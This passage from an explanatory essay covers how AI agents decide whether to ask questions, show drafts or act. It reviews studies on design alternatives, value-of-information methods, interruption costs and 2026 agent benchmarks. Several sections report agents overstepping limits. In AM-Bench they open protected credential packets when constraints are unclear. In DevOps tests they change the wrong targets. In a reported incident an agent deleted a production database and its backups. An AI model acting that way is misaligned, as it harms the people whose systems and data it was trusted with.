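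MindSpan's questions are a form of marked alternatives because they name the choice that separates one design from another. The ratings are encouraging, but Chen and colleagues didn't test the same alternatives without the labels. The two tools they compared, a commercial product and a research prototype, also differed in input, workflow and level of finish. They didn't judge the quality of the final designs either, so the study shows that people felt they had explored more, but not whether they ended up with better apps.

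The alternatives also took effort to use. Eleven participants found it hard to preview ideas at a glance, partly because an app needs several screens and MindSpan first described each idea in text. The form took up about a third of the average session, and ten people had difficulty starting with it. One said they did "not want to think about these things before visualizing something." Others valued the form because it made them think harder about the users' tasks. One participant suggested starting with a single concrete design and then varying it. That would give people something to react to sooner, though it could bring back the fixation that alternatives are meant to prevent.

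### What people notice in rough and polished drafts

Designers have long used rough drafts early on so that people discuss the idea before the details. Several of Chen and colleagues' participants said that polished screens drew their attention to fonts and colours, and one said that getting a single design straight away had "framed my mindset into focusing on visual refinement." In the recordings, people using Stitch did often make small visual changes. Yet participants gave both tools a median rating of 5 for helping them focus on concepts, so the rough screens had no clear advantage on that measure.

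Rough drafts don't prevent superficial comments either. Tohidi and colleagues' designs were hand-drawn on cards, and some people still suggested brighter colours. People who saw only the timeline design made 1.75 superficial suggestions on average, compared with 0.33 from people who saw it beside the other two. The difference wasn't significant for the other two designs, so the evidence is limited, but a second draft may do more than a rough finish to direct attention to what matters.

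The case for rough drafts is stronger when the principal is supposed to build on them. *Inkspire* describes a day spent with seven professional car designers, who complained that AI images looked "too complete" and left them to either use a design or discard it. The researchers therefore built a tool that turns each generated image into a faint outline for the designer to draw over. People who used it made many more sketches and reported more exploration than people using a standard sketch-to-image tool. But the tool also suggested visual analogies and produced a new image after every pen stroke, so the outlines may explain only part of the difference.

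Fourteen of Chen and colleagues' participants said polished screens suited their professional work better, and some needed them to show ideas to engineers or get feedback from users. Several were disappointed when a promising concept turned into a crude wireframe, a bare outline of a screen. Findings from usability research are mixed. Murphy and colleagues cite one study in which paper prototypes drew feedback similar to that on realistic ones, and another in which less realistic prototypes exaggerated usability problems.

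An agent can make some parts of a draft more finished than others. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users choose the level of finish for each part, with ordinary buttons left plain and unfamiliar features shown in detail. Similarly, for the quarterly report, the agent could show three bare outlines that treat the lost customer differently, along with one finished page so the manager can judge the prose.

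## Deciding whether to ask, draft or build: the value of information

The manager might need half an hour to read three outlines and a finished page. That time is well spent if it prevents a day of rewriting, but wasted if the agent would have guessed right anyway. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines the *value of information* as the expected utility of the best action after hearing an answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. Utility is a number for how well a result serves the principal, and "expected" means averaged over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. The agent should consult the principal if the value of information exceeds the utility lost by taking the principal's time and attention.

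In the example of the two spreadsheets that disagree about September, suppose the agent is 70 percent sure that the newer one is right, and that the manager would spend 40 minutes on corrections if the agent used the wrong one. If the agent uses the newer file, the expected correction time is 30 percent of 40 minutes, or 12 minutes. An answer from the manager would reduce that to zero, so it is worth 12 minutes of the manager's time, and the agent should ask if replying would take the manager two minutes.

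Now suppose the files disagree only in a column that the report doesn't use. The agent is just as unsure which file is right, but the answer is worth nothing because the report would be the same either way. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90 percent sure" doesn't account for this difference.

### Calculating the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the definition into a procedure that a language model can follow without extra training. At each turn, the agent does the following:

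1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. These probabilities make up its belief, *b*.
2. It works out the expected utility of each available action. The highest figure is V(*b*), the value of acting now.
3. It draws up a few candidate questions, all yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so that it can list every possible answer.
4. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is by imagining how a user with each of the possible wishes would reply.
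5. For each answer, it re-estimates its belief as if it had heard that answer, and finds the value of the best action again. It then averages these values over the answers.
6. It subtracts V(*b*) and the cost of asking, *c*.
7. If no question has a positive result, it acts. Otherwise it asks the best one, updates its belief with the real answer and starts again, up to a maximum number of questions.

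In symbols, the net value of a question *q* is

Σ p(*y* | *q*, *b*) · V(*b_y*) − V(*b*) − *c*

where *y* stands for each possible answer and *b_y* for the belief after hearing it. The language model estimates all the probabilities.

Dong and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, in four domains. In a guessing game, the agent earned 1 point for identifying the right animal out of 100. In medical diagnosis, it earned 10 points for choosing the right condition out of 15, using real conversations between doctors and patients. For flights, it saw five of a traveller's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. For online shopping, the researchers removed details from the requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

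They compared the method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever they felt unsure, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The number of questions and the confidence threshold must be tuned for each task by trying several settings and keeping the best.

Two of the conversations show how the stakes affect the decision to keep asking. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 points. In the diagnosis, the confidence-based agent stopped after nine questions, with 90 percent confidence that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome. The agent using the value of information estimated the value of continuing at 0.70, went on to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, the agent using the value of information stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, because another question was worth no more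 than the penalty. The confidence-based agent continued to question 17 and gave the same answer.

Across 20 combinations of task, model and cost, Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18. The largest lead was 1.36 points, with Gemini on the animal and medical tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information | Difference |
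|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The scores are consistent with totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would make a perfect score 20 before costs. The lead of 1.36 is also less certain than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model on the same tasks at the same cost leads by 0.26, scoring 4.05 with the method and 3.79 when simply told to ask if unsure.

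When the penalty for asking was highest, the method did worse than never asking, which was the best alternative. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects the gain to exceed the penalty. So Gemini probably overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

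The flight task gives a better idea of how many questions the method can save. With GPT-4.1, the method reached a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, while the agent that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to do as well. The method also needed no tuning, which matters in delegated work because a manager won't assign the same report nine times to find the best confidence threshold.

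### Adding drafts to the calculation

Dong and colleagues' agent chooses only between asking and acting, but a draft can also provide information. Software engineers have long valued prototypes for this reason. In *Software Engineering Economics*, Boehm called prototyping "a way of buying information". His 1981 book of the same name used decision theory to work out how much information to buy, according to SEBoK's reference page on the book. *Determining the Value of a Prototype* applies the same theory to set the maximum a development programme should pay for a demonstration.

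To include drafts, the agent needs to estimate how long the principal would take to read one and how likely it is to expose a mismatch. Here is an invented example, with all costs in minutes of the principal's time. If the agent's best guess is wrong and nobody notices until the end, the rework costs 120 minutes. A question costs 5, and the principal can answer it 40 percent of the time. A draft costs 15 and exposes a mismatch 90 percent of the time, after which the agent corrects it at no further cost to the principal. If *p* is the probability that the best guess is wrong, the expected costs are:

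| Choice | Expected cost | If *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 120*p* | 12 | 60 |
| Ask | 5 + 0.6 × 120*p* | 12.2 | 41 |
| Draft | 15 + 0.1 × 120*p* | 16.2 | 21 |

When the guess is as likely to be wrong as right, a draft takes 15 minutes and prevents 54 of the 60 minutes of expected rework, while a question takes 5 minutes and prevents 24. When the guess is probably right, building at once takes slightly less expected time than asking first and clearly less than drafting first. Asking beats building once *p*, the probability that the guess is wrong, is above about 0.10, and drafting beats asking above about 0.17.

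The result depends heavily on whether the principal can answer. If the manager could answer 90 percent of the time, as might be true for the September figures, the question would catch as many mistakes as the draft at a third of the cost. The manager might almost never be able to answer a question about the breezy prose. If *p* is 0.5 and the other numbers are unchanged, drafting is better when the principal can answer less than about 73 percent of the time.

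Expected rework is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the time needed to fix it, so both probability thresholds fall when mistakes take longer to fix. In this example, asking is worthwhile once expected rework exceeds 12.5 minutes, and drafting is better than asking once it exceeds 20 minutes.

| Rework if the guess is wrong | Asking beats building above | Drafting beats asking above |
|---|---|---|
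| 30 minutes | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 120 minutes | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 480 minutes | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A 5 percent chance of a mistake is enough to justify a draft if the task would take a full working day to redo. If the job takes only half an hour, the agent should usually just do it, because the finished work takes hardly any longer to correct than a draft.

These figures generously assume that the principal spends no extra time on corrections. If explaining each mismatch took the principal another 20 minutes, drafting would take 30 minutes at *p* = 0.5. That is still less than asking, but the threshold between asking and drafting would rise to about 0.24.

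The agent can also ask first and draft only when the principal has no answer. At *p* = 0.5, this takes an expected 17.6 minutes, less than drafting straight away. A 5-minute question is worth trying because it has a 40 percent chance of making a 15-minute draft unnecessary. This works only if principals admit when they don't know. The student who said "apartment" because she wanted an unfurnished place would have misled the agent, and there would have been no draft to correct the mistake.

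*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) formalizes learning from the user's reaction. The paper's agent compares asking with acting, and if the user can correct an action, it counts the value of that correction too. It considers what the user might want, predicts how a user who wanted that would correct the action, and estimates how much better its next attempt would be.

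In the tests, language models played the users who gave the tasks. When these simulated users could easily correct the agent's answers to ambiguous questions, the agent often found that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction. In a household planning task without such corrections, the agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked.

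An answer to a factual question takes seconds to produce and replace, so it can serve as its own draft. This doesn't work for a 40-page report unless the principal is willing to read it twice. Drafts are useful for long tasks because they make corrections nearly as easy as they are for short tasks.

### What an interruption costs

In the example, a question takes 5 minutes, but the actual burden depends on what the principal is doing when it arrives. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research made this part of the decision whether to ask. He described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to open the user's calendar or fill in an appointment. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help.

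LookOut then chose between doing nothing, asking and going ahead. Going ahead is best if the user wants the help and worst if they don't, while asking falls in between in both cases. Comparing expected utilities gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants help. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

These thresholds depend on the user's attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening the calendar saves the user 4 points of effort when they want it and wastes 1 point when they don't. If asking isn't an option, LookOut should open the calendar whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted window wastes 4 points, the threshold rises to 0.5. Horvitz also recorded how long several people spent on a message before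 opening the scheduling tools. They took longer with longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer on those messages.

Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is unclear. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. This is close to showing a draft, since the user starts from something roughly right. Horvitz described the design but did not measure how much time or annoyance it saved.

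In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey measured how much interruptions annoyed people. They first asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Another 16 people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. In some trials, a news story filled the screen and the participant had to choose a headline for it. The experimenter triggered this interruption at random, at a moment the researchers expected to be good (such as just after a correction), or at one they expected to be bad (such as halfway through typing).

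Annoyance was 56 percent higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration was 49 percent higher. Participants also rated the software as 43 percent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at good moments. Random moments fell in between, but they differed significantly from good moments only in time pressure, not in annoyance, frustration or perceived respect. Timing had no significant effect on how long people took to finish their tasks or return to them. Some of the annoyance came from full-screen news stories hiding the video clips people were watching.

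In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager answering emails after a holiday. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with questions, some about personnel matters and others about things like how many hot dogs to order for a party.

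| | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Errors per email | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People finished the emails about 10 percent faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, without making more errors, but they wrote slightly less and felt more stressed. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. Questions about the task were no less stressful than unrelated ones, so an agent can't assume that relevant questions are harmless.

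These experiments give little reason to add a fixed number of minutes for regaining concentration. But they do suggest that interruptions cause strain, which an estimate in minutes leaves out. Both experiments used short tasks that were easy to resume, and Mark and colleagues couldn't tell whether people would get used to the interruptions or find them worse over a whole day. An agent can reduce the strain by holding a question until the principal finishes something, though *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the value of an answer should depend on when it arrives.

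Developers can also tell an agent in words how disruptive its questions are, though discouraging questions may worsen the result. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was a busy executive whom it should disturb only to prevent a factual failure. The model gained 0.13 percent from each question, compared with 0.09 percent when it was told it was asking a supervisor, but it passed only 56 percent of the checkpoints in its tasks, compared with 64.9 percent.

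### Fixed budgets against estimated values

A principal can also limit the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested these limits, called interruption budgets, on eight models. The agents handled retail, airline, telecom and shopping requests from simulated users who gave details only when asked. With a budget of two, an agent could ask at most two optional questions, not counting the identity checks and confirmations that the company's rules required.

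To measure the burden on users, the researchers gave each question one point, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A language model rated both. Its rating of worth depended on whether the answer was missing from the conversation, impossible to look up, necessary for the task, and something the user could provide. Two people then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they had a preference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75 percent of the time. Questions that weren't worth asking made conversations tiring much more reliably than long questions did.

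| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward (points out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total reward under these budgets, but this range understates the loss from the limits, because an agent that never asks already earns much of the total. Agents limited to one question lost half of the reward that asking could add. Still, the questions they would have asked beyond the third added only about half as much reward per unit of attention as the average question. Merely telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by 16 percent.

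Zhang and colleagues also adapted Dong and colleagues' method. Before asking a question, the agent listed up to five interpretations of the user's needs, gave each a probability, proposed up to four questions and predicted the replies. It then asked the best question if it expected the answer to raise the probability of the leading interpretation by more than about 0.27. On its own, this check did not reduce the demand on the user's attention. Stricter thresholds made agents ask less, but those agents earned less reward than agents with a simple budget that demanded the same amount of attention.

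The fairest comparison used three GPT models under the same budgets, with and without the check. Both versions asked almost the same number of questions, for example 1.61 and 1.63 per conversation with a budget of two. With the check, the judge rated the questions 8.8 points lower out of 100, and agents earned 4.6 fewer points of reward for the same demand on attention. The check replaced the agent's own question in 36 percent of cases, so it seems to have made the model's choices worse.

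### How a sound rule can fail

One reason is that the adapted method estimated how much an answer would reduce uncertainty rather than how much it would improve the result. In the version of the spreadsheet example where the files differ only in an unused column, it would still ask which file is right, even though the answer would not affect the result. In an earlier run without a budget, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.00 between the estimated value of the questions that passed the check and the value the judge gave them, so the estimates did not help identify which questions were worth asking. They note that this is evidence about their adaptation and does not test the original method on its original tasks.

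A method that does estimate utility still relies on the model for its numbers, and the model may overestimate or underestimate the chance that its guess is correct. These two errors don't waste the same amount of time. In the invented example, suppose the guess has an even chance of being wrong but the agent puts the risk at 5 percent. It builds at once and loses 60 minutes on average, when showing a draft would have reduced the expected loss to 21. If the risk is really 5 percent and the agent thinks it is even, it shows a draft and loses an expected 15.6 minutes, when building would have lost 6. Overconfidence therefore wastes 39 minutes, compared with fewer than 10 for excessive caution, so an agent with unreliable estimates should lean towards showing a draft when rework would take a long time.

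Picking the question with the highest estimated value adds another error, because the agent tends to pick one it has overrated. This happens even when its estimates are right on average, and the error grows as the agent considers more questions.

The agent also has to predict the principal's replies. Dong and colleagues' procedure gives each question a fixed set of answers, which suits "Is the animal a mammal?" but makes little allowance for a reply like "I'd have to see it". An agent that assumes the manager can describe the right tone will overvalue a question about tone and undervalue a sample page. And if the agent's list of interpretations omits the true requirement, no calculation over that list will lead the agent to ask about it.

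Better models may make better estimates, but more reasoning does not guarantee better estimates. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning agents asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Their own method scores possible actions by how well they would serve each possible user, and its good results suggest that estimated values can work when they measure usefulness directly. Models also differ in how well they ask. On the telecom tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

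Simpler checks that don't estimate probabilities can also help. Zhang and colleagues gave a budgeted agent a record of everything the user had said and had it review each question before asking. The agent blocked a question if the record held the answer or if it could look the answer up. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13 percent with little loss of reward. The review removed 20 percent of the questions the judge rated worst and only 5 percent of those rated best. On the shopping tasks, though, the agent sometimes mistook options on a product page for things the user had asked for, and so blocked questions it should have asked.

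Boehm had expected trouble with the numbers. He warned that the probabilities in such calculations are hard to estimate accurately, and offered five conditions to check instead. Buying information makes sense when

- the options differ greatly in how well they turn out, depending on something unknown;
- the unfavourable possibility is reasonably likely;
- the investigation will probably reveal the truth;
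- it doesn't cost too much or finish too late;
- it has useful side effects, such as training or better relations with the customer.

Boehm had seen teams ignore these conditions. Some built prototypes of familiar, straightforward software and learned almost nothing. Others built simulations that produced their first results a week after the proposal had gone out.

An agent can apply the same checks to the quarterly report without precise calculations. The colour of the charts fails the first condition, because either colour will do. The treatment of the lost customer meets the first four, because the wrong choice could embarrass the manager in front of the board, the agent has little basis for guessing, and a one-page outline would probably settle it in a few minutes, provided the manager receives it before the agent has written the rest.

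## What AI agents fail to ask about when instructions are incomplete

Boehm's conditions help only with uncertainties that the agent has noticed. The sales manager never said whether the agent may open the customer records behind the quarterly totals. If the agent sees nothing unusual about opening them, it won't consider asking. In 2026, several research groups measured how agents handle gaps like this one by withholding part of the instructions and recording whether the agents asked for the missing part, guessed or gave up.

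### Seven versions of each task

The researchers behind *AM-Bench* adapted 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting permissions on a shared directory and reporting on access logs. Each task has one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the agent has to deliver, the context covers the inputs and tools it needs, and the constraints say what it may open or change. Here are three of the tasks, each with a different part altered:

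| Task and part altered | Full instructions | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a file (goal) | Count the lines and submit the number | "Pick a suitable summary" | Names the file but not what to do with it |
| Write a sales report (context) | Use only the authoritative source and submit in the format shown | Work out the right context from the available sources | No guidance on choosing a source or on how to submit |
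| Schedule a customer meeting (constraint) | Do not open protected profiles or validation packets | Avoid clearly secret material, and decide whether the readiness profile is needed | Use any readiness or validation material that seems useful |

The researchers also changed the tool descriptions. In the full version of the meeting task, the tool that fetches the validation packet carries a warning that the packet exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The ambiguous version describes the packet as something used to complete the submission. The missing version just calls it the complete packet for the task.

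A harness is the software that manages a model's context and runs its tools. The researchers ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. They judged every run against the full instructions. A run succeeded if it was both complete, meaning the agent produced the right result by the required steps, and compliant, meaning the agent broke none of the constraints, including any it had never seen. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished.

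| Version | Complete | Compliant | Success | Agent asked | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 166,000 |
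| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 125,900 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 138,100 |

When the goal was ambiguous or missing, completion fell by an average of 57.2 percentage points. Some of that drop is reasonable, because an agent should ask for more information when an instruction only names a file. But many runs ended with neither a result nor a question. The researchers looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. With the goal missing, 112 of its 141 runs broke no rule but left the task unfinished, and the agent asked for information in only 55 of those 112.

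When the context was unclear, agents tended to search. They used about 66,600 more tokens per run than with full instructions, a 62 percent increase. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so they roughly track cost.) In the closer look at GLM-5.3, the agent consulted an irrelevant source in 75 percent of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1 percent with full instructions. Searching seldom made up for the unclear context, and completion still fell by 51.3 points.

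When the instructions had gaps in the constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. When the constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. They asked a question in about one run in twenty. A principal will usually notice a gap in the goal, because the result is wrong or never arrives, but a gap in the constraints is harder to notice because the job looks finished.

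The success rate of zero is weak evidence of how often agents would break rules in ordinary work, because the instructions in the missing version of the meeting task encouraged the agent to use validation material and didn't warn that the packet held credentials. A careful human assistant might well have opened it too. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because its instructions still told agents to avoid clearly secret material. Across the tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in fewer than half of the runs and asked in only 5.8 percent.

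### What answers would have recovered

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. If an agent asked at least one question in a run, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average result for the same model, harness and task under full instructions. They left all other results unchanged.

By this estimate, answers would have helped agents complete a good deal of unfinished work, raising success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing and from 19.4 to 29.1 percent when the context was missing. When the constraint was missing, success would have risen only from zero to 3.2 percent and compliance from 4.7 to 9.4 percent, so most of the violations would have remained.

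The method assumes that the reply supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as if it had known it all from the start. Any relevant question counts, so an agent that asked only about time zones would get credit for learning about the forbidden packet. The estimate also doesn't count violations the agent committed before asking. These assumptions mostly overstate the benefit of asking, so the real gains would probably be smaller. The conclusion about constraints is more secure, because most of the violations remain even under these generous assumptions.

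Answers about constraints would have helped if agents had asked for them. When a constraint was missing and the agent asked a question, an estimated 65 percent of runs would have gone from failure to success, about the same as for missing context. But those questions addressed only 4 percent of the failures that full instructions would have prevented, compared with 37 percent when the goal was missing.

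The harness strongly affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3 percent in OpenClaw. When the constraint was missing, it still asked in 26 percent of its NullClaw runs. Models that did well with complete instructions did not necessarily do well with incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates with complete instructions and the two lowest with incomplete ones.

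### Agents ask when they can see a choice

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) helps explain which gaps in their instructions agents notice. The researchers tested agents on DevOps, the work of updating and running live software. They were concerned about accidents like one at PocketOS that year, in which an agent reportedly working on a staging system (a rehearsal copy of the real one) deleted the company's production database and its backups.

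The researchers wrote 32 instructions for each of 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old code branches or silencing an alert. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. For example, one might name the branch to delete, while another might refer only to "the old one". The agents could act without anyone's approval. The researchers compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or gone further than the task required. Both appear as overstepping in the table.

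| Model and harness | Asked | Did only the intended action | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode but overstepped equally often in both, so the extra questions evidently did not replace the harmful actions. DeepSeek V4, which almost never asked, acted correctly most often and also overstepped most often.

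Agents asked more as the target became less certain, though they often guessed anyway. When the instruction identified the target precisely, 68 percent of the runs where an agent acted were safe. With the vaguest references, the safe share fell to 9 percent. Vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 63 percent of runs at the second-vaguest level but in 50 percent at the vaguest.

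The possible damage from a mistake hardly affected whether agents acted, although consulting the principal is more worthwhile when a mistake would do more damage. Agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0 percent when it could have spread through a shared or live system. This test was fairly weak because it had only two levels of danger and conveyed them only through wording, but all five combinations of model and harness showed almost no response to the difference.

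Ji and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can see. If there are four old branches, it can ask which one the user means. A vague description of the action gives it nothing specific to ask about, and a warning of danger does not identify a missing fact. The same explanation fits the *AM-Bench* results. Agents asked far more often when the goal was absent than when it was ambiguous, presumably because an absent goal is hard to overlook, while an ambiguous one lets them pick a reading and carry on. A missing prohibition is even harder to notice, because instructions can look complete without it.

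Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. Later research on larger projects tested stronger models and gave them every opportunity to ask.

### Questioning a client before building

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) based 100 tasks on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each client had paid at least $4,000 for new software. A language model played the client. It knew the full requirements but answered only what the coding agent asked, and a second model checked its replies. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked, then had to build the software without further contact. It passed a task only if the software met every acceptance test.

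The researchers ran two of the models under three conditions:

| Tasks passed | No contact with the client | After asking questions | With full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

There is strong evidence that asking questions helps. For one model, it closed 62 percent of the gap in pass rates between having no contact with the user and having the full requirements. For the other, it closed 52 percent. Questions helped most when the agent asked them before coding. When agents could keep asking while they coded, the pass rates fell to 26 and 13 percent.

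Still, the agents stopped asking questions while many requirements remained hidden. Depending on which of the nine models they used, they fully uncovered an average of 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the initial request. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 percent of the tasks. Agents might uncover more with a real client, who might volunteer a requirement that nobody had asked about. The agents' instructions also discouraged them from opening with a general questionnaire, and the researchers did not count partly revealed requirements.

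Agents sometimes misunderstood the answers they got or failed to act on them. Li and colleagues gave a separate copy of each agent the same conversation and quizzed it on the requirements. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the copies gave wrong answers 3 to 6 percent of the time and incomplete ones 2 to 15 percent of the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that its program should reject malformed data and accept a valid but empty history, but the program it wrote converted one kind of malformed input into an empty history and accepted it. The client could have found this mistake by trying the program with bad data, but not from the conversation alone.

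*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between learning requirements and meeting them. Agents had to build 480 programs from short requests and could ask up to 16 questions each. The six models uncovered between 44 and 74 percent of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.5 uncovered more than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7 percent against 69.6), but its programs passed slightly fewer tests. On a smaller set of 50 programs, the researchers gave agents all the answers they could have got by asking, before any coding began. Four of the six models still did worse than when they had one complete, organised document. Separate answers seem to be harder to build from than a single document, even when the agent doesn't have to find them.

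Agents can also stop asking questions too early or too late. In tests that Wang, Han and colleagues report in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, Gemini CLI ended the interview early in 17 percent of runs and often misjudged what the simulated user wanted. Claude Code and Cursor CLI used nearly all the questions they were allowed, but the later ones added little when the task was to write a specification.

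Wang and colleagues built an agent called Buddy that first drafts the specification for its own use. It lists the assumptions it had to make and the points it couldn't settle. Simulated users decide the ones that the real user's past conversations make clear, and Buddy asks the real user about the rest. Its finished specifications scored about the same as Claude Code's (4.28 and 4.24 out of 5), and it asked significantly fewer questions. Drafting may help an agent find its questions, as Berry and Wing's conjecture about second attempts would suggest, but Buddy's use of past conversations could account for much of the reduction in questions.

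These tests favour questions because each simulated client has a full set of requirements or preferences before the interview starts and can consult it to answer. Li and colleagues also left out design-oriented jobs that they could not grade objectively. Nothing in their tests resembles the manager's dislike of breezy prose or the undecided matter of how to treat the lost customer. Questions would probably uncover a smaller share of requirements like those.

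In the real conversations behind the Upwork tasks, where clients added requirements after the initial request, on average 69 percent of the additions came in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. The other 31 percent came later, and some of them may have been reactions to work the freelancer had delivered, but Li and colleagues did not analyse what prompted them.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

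Automatic tests, like questions, can only cover requirements that someone has thought of. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of people who know the code, using agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what the task required but could not be used as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general code quality. METR warned against relying on the exact figures because the sample was so small.

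METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and maintainers decide whether to merge it. According to The Decoder, four experienced developers reviewed 296 AI-written PRs. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower for current agents.

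Unstated requirements explain only part of this. A maintainer may expect new tests with every change without saying so in the bug description. But The Decoder reports that many of the rejected changes had functional errors and failed to fix the underlying problem. Those agents may have had all the information they needed and still made mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also be too strict, because their writers meant them to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

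OpenAI also notes that the descriptions and changes in these benchmarks often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Human contributors can revise a change after reading the comments, but the agents in METR's study could not, so METR does not treat the rejection rate as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. A pull request works here as a very late draft, because the maintainer can notice the missing tests only after the agent has written all the code.

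### What the principal can notice in a draft

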